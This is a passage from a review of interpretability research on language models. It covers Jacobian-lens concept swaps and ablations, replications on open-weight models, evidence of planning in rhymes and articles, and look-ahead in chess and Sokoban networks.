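The first two swaps both insert 63, but one leads to 70 and the other to 133. A vector that only promoted words associated with 63 couldn't produce both results. As with the squares in Othello-GPT, the effect of the edit depends on the computation that remains. The last row suggests that the model adds 4 and 17 without using the J-lens vectors for those numbers. This evidence comes from only one prompt, and the researchers selected which parts of the computation to display, but no other swap in the study comes closer to showing the network applying an operation to a value it has just been given.

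### One swap, many questions

The France-to-China swap is a more direct test of reuse because each question should lead to a different answer. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four possible arguments, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap. Testing each pair on four questions made 48 trials per category and 192 in total.

The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials overall, but the success rate varied widely by category. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, and the swap worked more often for months.

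These figures count each answer separately, but editing a shared representation should change all four answers for a pair together. The six failures for countries must fall within two to six of the 12 pairs, so the same edit correctly changed all four answers for the other six to ten pairs. This is strong evidence of reuse for countries. But all 16 questions depend on the swapped concept, so the experiment didn't check whether answers that don't depend on it stayed the same.

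When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new concept often appeared lower in its list of predictions. Some swaps may have failed because they were too weak, since doubling their strength helped. But a stronger swap would also do more to promote words associated with the new concept.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each original concept was present by the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest. Number words may score low because the model calculates with small integers outside J-space, or because it represents them in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. In the arithmetic example, swapping the results 21 and 42 worked, but swapping 4 and 17, which were already in the prompt, did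 not. This is compatible with the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

### The part of a concept that changes the answer

A successful swap along a J-lens vector doesn't show that this direction is special. Some other direction for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore constructed a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into its J-space component, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They then ran swaps on 90 two-step questions:

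| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder accounted for most of the variance but had less than half the effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even this effect came mostly through J-space, because later layers used the remainder to write the new concept back into J-space. When the researchers blocked this, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent.

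The comparison between 61 and 28 percent is convincing evidence that the small J-space component matters more than its size would suggest. The 6 percent figure is less clear, because holding the J-space part at its original value preserves the old concept as well as blocking the new one. Some swaps may have failed because the old concept still counteracted the change.

A simpler experiment gave a similar result. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped in a different item, scaling all the edits to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five predictions in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the J-space component, but in only 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

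### Flexible and automatic use

Not every use of a concept goes through J-space. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the model went on writing Spanish after the swap to "French" in J-space. If every use did, the swap should have changed all behaviour that depends on the concept, including the language the model wrote in.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several more tasks with the same passage. The swap changed the model's answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when it was asked how to say "hello" in the passage's language, and from the peseta to the franc when it was asked for the currency before the euro. But when they inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still correctly answered yes. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers about the language but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting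 the odd sentence. The name of the language could be read from the activations about equally well in all these tasks.

In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the J-space representation of "Spanish" is deployable for questions about the language and inert when the model continues the text. The model still has information about the language when it continues the text, because Spanish words and grammar appear throughout the passage. It can presumably use them without going through a general concept of Spanish.

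In the experiment with Spanish, the concept was always present in J-space. A second experiment shows that the task can also determine whether information appears there at all. The researchers gave Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue a passage, Claude has to track the number of characters in a line so it can break the next one in the right place. It broke the line correctly, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the count, Claude answered "F", and after the swap it answered "S", the first letter of every number in the sixties.

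The network therefore seems to have one form of the count for breaking lines and another for answering questions about the count or using it in a further step. A researcher who tested only line breaks would conclude that editing the count has no effect, and one who tested only questions would miss the form used for line breaks.

In a third experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens. They also trained a probe for the code's real language and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction hardly affected this probe's reading, whereas real Python code changed it substantially. The same pattern held for imagined changes to tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Reasoning about a hypothetical case requires keeping it separate from the actual one, and this result suggests that the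 network can do that. It doesn't show that the network can work out what would follow if the code really were in Python.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing the difference between naming something and deliberately avoiding it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for France from the early layers of J-space's range barely affected naming, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing an unrelated vector from the same category had a much smaller effect.

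So the network can use a concept for one purpose at one depth and another elsewhere. The lack of an effect on naming doesn't mean the early representation was unused, since the model needed it for the opposite instruction.

### Removing most of J-space

Each swap changes one or two concepts. To see what J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer. They varied the strength of the ablation by changing how many layers it covered.

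The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but had far less effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. The predictions that did change often depended on a fact the model had to infer from the context, such as the subject of a medical paper or a botanist's nationality. The text was still fluent, but the model replaced the specific prediction with a more generic one.

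The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 kinds of task:

| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Performance well below that of Haiku 4.5 without ablation |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a text | Open-ended trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summarising |
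| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the multiple-choice and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, and only the trivia scores fell sharply, so the answer format could explain part of the pattern. Most tasks on the left involve choosing an option or copying words from a text, while those on the right require the model to produce its own words. The ablation left the likely next token intact, but not a word the model would need several tokens later.

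Two other results suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. The ablation hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, even though writing out the reasoning takes far more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold in J-space. Dehaene and Naccache also report preliminary results from a test in which the last word of a sequence depended on the first, so that "river" always came last if "violin" came first. With J-space ablated, the model could still complete the sequence when the two words were adjacent, but it did worse when other words separated them. The answer is a single word in both cases, so its format can't account for the difference.

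The words "flexible" and "automatic" are still a problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition, so the result would be uninformative. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will depend on J-space. The ablation results are therefore more useful for showing which tasks suffer than for confirming a general theory.

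### Replications on other models

The lens needs access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's, but they can repeat the experiments on models with public weights. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, rebuilt 11 groups of experiments and ran them on three such models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer, while the two smaller models, Ouro and Huginn, pass activations through the same layers repeatedly.

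| Test | Claude | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step swaps that succeeded | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Two-step questions answered correctly without a swap | – | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Swaps that succeeded across the 16 questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's, even though Qwen answered only 63 percent of the two-step questions correctly before any swap, so the main swap results are not specific to Anthropic's models. Huginn's low scores are harder to interpret, because a swap has little to redirect when a model can't answer the original questions.

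Wang and Reid's ablations had a weaker effect than Anthropic's. When they removed the J-lens vector for the concept that a question was about, Qwen still gave 72 percent of its previously correct answers. Removing an unrelated vector never changed an answer, so the effect was specific to the concept. When they removed ten J-lens vectors, Qwen still gave 64 percent of those answers, compared with 97 percent when they removed ten random token vectors. The tasks and methods were not identical to Anthropic's, but Qwen evidently either has other ways to reach many of these answers or represents the concepts partly in directions that the lens doesn't find.

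Some of the other findings did not replicate. For example, Wang and Reid gave the models a category and asked them to bring a particular absent concept to mind. In all three models, the concept was no more readable than comparable concepts they hadn't asked for. Wang and Reid argue that the lens can't detect information that isn't influencing the output, so it can't distinguish a concept that a model is keeping for later use from one that isn't there.

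Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, also undid edits, as Othello-GPT did when it restored a disc's original colour. A swap during only one of the later passes succeeded in 21 to 29 percent of trials, while a swap sustained through passes two to four succeeded in 38 percent. After failed edits to the second pass alone, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place, because the later passes had recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

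Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that J-space picks out something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations researchers come up with after seeing the results.

### How much follows from the definition

Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that editing them affects the output. The definition guarantees, at least for small changes and on average, that adding the vector for "ant" makes the model more likely to output "ant", but not that the model will output "six" for the number of legs an ant has. The two-step and arithmetic swaps are therefore real findings, while the experiments in which the model only names a concept are partly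 a check that the lens works as intended.

The same reasoning casts more doubt on the claim that J-space is a broadcast system that many parts of the network read from. To support this claim, Gurnee and colleagues report that MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and that some attention heads copy J-space contents between token positions. But Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache, point out that a method that looks for influential directions should be expected to find directions with large effects inside the network, and these may have little else in common. For instance, concepts used in arithmetic and concepts used in creative writing could influence later layers through entirely separate mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but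 aren't convinced that they form a single system.

Mathematical work also shows that the lens is selective. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive that it favours, roughly, directions along which small changes grow as they pass through the network, consistently across activations. This explains some of the earlier results without assuming a shared workspace, although Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether one exists. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that the lens mainly reflects predictions about the near future of the text, concentrated on a few concepts. A word in the readout may therefore be an intermediate step, a word the model is about to write, or both, and only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

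### Concepts without a single word

The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it can't properly represent a concept whose name takes several tokens. It showed "black" when a model was considering blackmail, and "phot" when the unstated step was photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of the failed swaps.

They tried to solve the problem with a "template lens". For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages and computed the direction that best separated them from passages leading to other words. With these directions, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Across 112 swaps, the template lens worked about as well for long names as for short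 ones, while the ordinary lens succeeded much less often for names with more than one token.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) found the template lens much less effective on five other models. Its own method builds a direction for a whole concept from several token directions, and swaps using these directions promoted the intended answer in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. On a stricter measure of clean swaps, the method scored 15.7 to 59.4 percent, compared with 1.4 to 9.8 percent for the template lens. Adding the new concept alone promoted the new answer in 20 to 58 percent of trials, and removing the old concept alone almost never did. The full exchange produced clean swaps most often. These results support Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for some of the failures, since concepts that the original lens can't name can still be swapped. They also show that success depends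 heavily on how researchers construct the directions.

Giving the lens a larger vocabulary would not reveal how the concepts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens treats J-space as a flat collection of concepts. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them, and a readout of "France", "Germany", "Paris" and "Berlin" wouldn't show which city is the capital of which country. The France swap shows that later layers can take a new country and return the right capital. The relation between a country and its capital must be stored somewhere in those layers, where the lens can't read it and the swap doesn't change it.

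## Evidence that a model plans ahead

Swapping France for China changed an answer the model was about to give. A plan concerns something further ahead and should also affect the steps leading to it. For example, a person who wants to end a line of verse with "rabbit" has to choose earlier words that lead to an animal. If a network does the same, it is using a representation of a future state to choose its present output, which is one of the main uses of an internal model.

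### A predictable future

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded language models' activations at the end of a prompt, before the models had written anything, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict properties of the whole response. These included its length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probes beat random guessing on all six properties tested, and they predicted the length of a response much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. The researchers count a model as planning its response if a probe can make non-trivial predictions of this kind.

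*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a counterexample to reject the rule that a model is planning whenever a probe can predict its later outputs from its current state. A network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on by adding two each time plans nothing, but a probe that reads the current number can predict the output ten steps later.

A probe may be able to predict several of the six properties from features of the question, even if the model hasn't planned its response. A probe that can tell hard medical questions from easy ones can predict which answers will be wrong, although the model presumably didn't plan its mistakes. A complicated maths problem takes more steps than a simple one, whether or not the model has worked out those steps in advance. Beating random guessing doesn't rule out these explanations. Dong and colleagues say that whether the representations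 influence the response still needs to be tested.

Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test on the story animals, using prompts that gave the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probes did about as well as the earlier ones. They then copied the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, into a second prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations held a plan, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases on every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

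The model could still read the original opening sentence through the other tokens, so it may choose an animal only when it reaches that word, using the same clues as the probe. The sentences also suggest this. For example, one introduces "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit almost any animal.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it has a representation that causes it to output a particular word or concept at least two tokens later (*forward planning*). The same representation must also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes that word or concept fit (*backward planning*).

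In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital. Requiring backward planning as well therefore excludes a model that looks up a fact early and merely keeps it until it is needed.

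### How a model arrives at "an accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is one of the simplest tasks that can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an", the model has to use information about a word it hasn't written yet.

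To trace the computation, they used transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, again as a sum of a few directions. The researchers could then calculate how strongly each feature raised the features after it and the scores of the output words. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the path ran as follows:

1. At the word "is", features for accounting became active.
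2. These raised features that promote the word "accountant" or its first piece, "acc".
3. Those in turn raised features that promote the word "an".

Other features probably responded only to the need for an article and promoted "a" and "an" alike, leaving the accountant features to determine which one the model chose. The accountant features seemed to represent the word in any context, not just in planning.

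All five models usually got "a" right, which is the more common article both in English and in the test. The two smallest models never chose "an", the 4- and 8-billion models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion model was right in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The smaller models usually produced the expected profession once the researchers supplied the correct article, so their errors didn't come from an inability to identify the profession. In a similar task with "is" and "are", small models calculated that one dog was left, but the answer didn't influence the verb before it, and they wrote that there "are 1 dog".

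The researchers then set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Where "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help. Where "a" was correct, neither edit had much effect. A model that writes "a" by default needs a plan only when the correct article is "an", so the evidence for planning comes from the 105 of 458 prompts that call for "an".

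A simpler explanation is that boosting the accountant features promotes "an" directly, as an edit towards China might promote "Beijing". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all the other features at their original values. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

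The model probably does not treat "an accountant" as a single long word, with "an" as merely its beginning. If it did, boosting the accountant features in an unrelated story should usually produce the article along with the noun. Boosting them often produced "accountant" but seldom "an accountant". The single-word explanation is also less plausible for "is 1 dog", which is hardly a fixed phrase.

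This is good evidence of planning over a distance of one word, but the ability is inconsistent. In Spanish, where the article has to match the gender of the noun, even the 14-billion-parameter model chose "la" correctly in no more than 60 percent of cases, and editing the planning features had little effect. In a small test on Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", replacing one planned noun with another produced the expected measure word in about 20 percent of cases for the smallest model and 52 percent for the best. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those common in the training data.

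### Couplets in Qwen

A rhyme leaves more room to plan, because the first line of a couplet sets the required sound a whole line in advance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had the Qwen models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time.

The model's circuit suggests that it mostly leaves the rhyme until late. It shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Partway through, features that normally precede the end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound of the last word, and copy that sound forward. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features too early, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two tokens ahead of time.

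To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The other words in that line also changed more than random variation between samples would explain.

Backward planning requires the words changed by steering to lead up to the new rhyme, and there was no sign that they did. The researchers removed the last word from the line written under steering and from the line written without it, then had the models complete both while steering them towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often there than in the original line, but they did not. When the models completed the steered line without further steering, they used the old rhyme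 in close to 60 percent of cases.

Some features seemed to reflect planning over a short distance. Boosting a feature for "night" while the model continued a children's story led the model to write that a girl saw a cat "in the night". But only about 10 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs in this experiment contained the chosen word, made sense and had clearly adapted to the word. Such features also appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

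### "Rabbit", "fight" and "light" in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, seems to plan further ahead. Anthropic's researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

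Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the edit changed the planned word and not only the planned sound. The rest of the line changed to fit the new word. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, while "a powerful" does not, so the example meets both conditions. The same edit had no effect at other tokens.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. In the one larger test, Anthropic's researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. This figure measures only forward planning, meaning whether the line ends with the injected word, and not whether the earlier words lead up to it. Some of the new lines do lead up to their last word, such as "Shelves lined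 with stories, vibrant and green". In another, "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a bot named Claude, the word just replaces the rhyme. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds an example from a later Claude model, using the Jacobian lens. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the preceding word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". Both words again rhyme with the first line, so the swap changed which suitable rhyme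 the model chose.

In this experiment the researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one just before "coming", so the result shows that the intended rhyme influenced the word before it, as "accountant" influenced "an". It doesn't show that the model depended on a plan stored at the start of the line. The edits confined to the newline token in the "rabbit" example are better evidence for that.

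### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests whether other models keep a plan at the newline. It compares the last word of the first line, such as "fright", with the newline after it. The comparison covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

In the largest model of each family, linear probes at the newline predicted the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later, much better than probes on the tokens that followed. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. These three models would all count as planning at the newline under the rule that Dong and colleagues proposed.

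Ma and Rui then ran pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different sounds, for example "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with the second prompt's word. With all layers copied at once, the results included:

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
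| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored at the newline. In the other models, the probe read information that had no effect from that position, much like the unused copy of the tile in the ring world. Whenever these models used the sound, they took it from the word "fright" itself.

Copying activations one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B showed that the last word had most of the influence on the rhyme until about layer 30, and the newline had most of it after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads passed to the newline, the rhyme switched in 57 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent when they replaced the entire activation at the best single layer. Changing randomly chosen heads never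 switched the rhyme.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the results for a single layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. The experiment also tested only the rhyme, not whether the rest of the line led up to it. Gemma-3-27B might store the sound at the newline and not use it until the last word is due. Ma and Rui have therefore found where one model keeps the information that a plan would need, but they haven't shown that the model plans the line.

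### Why the results differ

Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, and report both forward and backward planning in all of them. Their method is simple enough to apply at that scale. To steer a couplet from the sound "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations $x$ at one token over 85 first lines with each ending and added a multiple of the difference:

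$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

Adding $s$ at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, it did so about as often as the model rhymed correctly without $s$. One line from Gemma2 9B changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

That result is weak evidence of a plan. Steering at the last word of the first line changes the model's record of the sound it has to match, and a model that looks back at that word only when it needs a rhyme would respond the same way. Steering at the newline is more informative. It had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's findings.

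The test of backward planning is more interesting. The models were given only the second line, with its last word removed, and asked to fill in that word without steering. They chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the line had originally been written under steering, they favoured the new rhyme in the same way. For example, "light" is a natural ending for "bathed in a golden".

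This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, and since both studies included Qwen3, a difference between model families can't be the whole explanation. The methods also differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which may have hidden a small advantage of the prepared line. They also edited only the sound features they could identify, and their search missed some. Maar and colleagues' averages capture everything that differs between the two sets of lines, which could include meaning. The words "night", "bright" and "light" are related in meaning as well as sound, so steering towards lines that end in them might make the new line about brightness or darkness, and "light" would then be easy to guess.

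The studies agree more on timing. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen's example, "in the night", also spans only a few words. Both sets of results would make sense if open models typically prepare the last phrase of a line rather than the whole line.

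The article results conflict in a similar way. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, such as from "eye" to "heart", and the article changed to match in all 23 models, whereas the smallest Qwen models in the other study never chose "an". But each pair of answers had one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a". The average difference between them may have contained the article as well as the noun, so steering could have changed the article directly. Hanna and Ameisen designed their edits with the other features held fixed to detect this kind of shortcut.

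Some differences between models are probably real. Size helps within a family, but it isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma2 9B does. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the newline, while Qwen's and Llama's join them in one token, but that isn't enough either, since the smaller Gemma-3 models share Gemma's tokenizer and don't use the newline. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why the type of training might matter. When a model learns to predict existing text, the correct "an" is supplied even if the model would have written "a", so its planning mistakes don't affect the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so they would. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on couplets.

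### Look-ahead in a chess network

Rhymes are a limited test of planning, because almost any rhyming word works and nothing the model writes can make the goal impossible to reach. Chess is a stronger test, because whether a move is good depends on the opponent's reply and on what becomes possible afterwards. The rules of chess also determine whether a planned line of play works.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a transformer with a separate search procedure that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers switched off the search and examined only the transformer, which processes each position once and outputs a move. Unlike Othello-GPT, the transformer receives the whole board as input, with one token for each square, so the researchers asked whether it also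 represents positions that haven't arisen.

In one puzzle from the study, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who doesn't see the third move has no reason to give up the knight. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, to favour positions where looking ahead matters.

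For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square of the third move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Copying it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the one the researchers had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

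An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, that is, from a consequence to the decision that led to it. Blocking that one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Another experiment comes closer to testing a transition rule. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. For example, a "rook head" on h4 attends to squares a rook could reach from there. In the puzzle, the rook isn't on h4 yet. The researchers blocked the information leaving the square of the third move, but only in heads for the piece that would move there. In 60 percent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little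 difference. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached, which none of the rhyme experiments require. It may still track only the few squares that matter rather than construct the whole future position.

A probe designed to imitate the head in layer 12 predicted the square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. Combined with the evidence from the edits, this result helps check what the square represents. Without that evidence, it would be open to the same objection as the probes for story animals.

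Later work extended and qualified these findings. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which seems to be close to the network's limit. The importance of future squares varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and the head in layer 12 mattered most in only one type. This suggests several specialised procedures rather than one general one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the solution and then gives a different answer. It concludes that other learned preferences can override look-ahead in such cases. A move's correctness therefore doesn't prove whether the network looked ahead.

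### Comparing alternatives

Following one line of play to its end is only part of what people mean by planning. A player also considers another line and chooses the better one. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines this way. The 2025 follow-up reports evidence that the network can consider several branches before choosing a move.

The rhyme experiments can't distinguish stored concept features from a usable internal model. Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, so it represented two candidate rhymes. But it could have picked the one with the stronger activation without working out what either line would look like. Either way, we would expect one candidate to take the other's place when the other is suppressed.

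The puzzle game Sokoban is better suited to the question. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search and no description of the rules. Using linear probes, they could read the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these readings formed a route across the board. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network tended to follow it, so the route affected the network's moves rather than only letting an observer predict them.

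The network in that study performs several rounds of computation before each move, so the researchers could watch its routes develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that couldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that could. It also solved more levels when given extra rounds before its first move.

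Discarding a route because it fails is closer to comparing alternatives than anything in the couplets. But a network could do this while representing only one route at a time, by repairing it until it works. To show that a network compares two options, researchers would need a position with two workable routes, both readable in the activations. They could then edit the represented outcome of the preferred route, for example so that its last push leaves a box stuck in a corner, without changing the other route. A network that compares outcomes should switch to the second route after this edit, but stay with the first if the second is edited to fail instead.

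## Whether models use what they represent in new tasks

Leela and the Sokoban network looked ahead in the games they had trained on. A stricter test is whether a network that has learned a structure in one task can use it in another. The question about moving France's capital to Lyon is one such test, but language models are trained on so much text about real countries that it is hard to tell whether they inferred an answer or recalled it. Several groups have therefore used small invented worlds whose structure is new to the models and known exactly to the researchers.

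### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, put unrelated words on the squares of a grid. The prompt contained only the words along a random walk, which moves to a neighbouring square at each step. If "apple" is next to "brick" and above "cloud", those two words often come straight after "apple", while words from the far side of the grid never do. As the walk got longer, the model's activations for neighbouring words moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

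Lepori and colleagues repeated this with grids of 16 and 25 words and lines of the same lengths, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. They averaged each word's activations over a stretch of 50 tokens and measured how well the averages $h_i$ fitted the grid. One measure is the normalised Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

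Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours' activations lie close together. The other measure, distance correlation, compares the straight-line distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between their squares.

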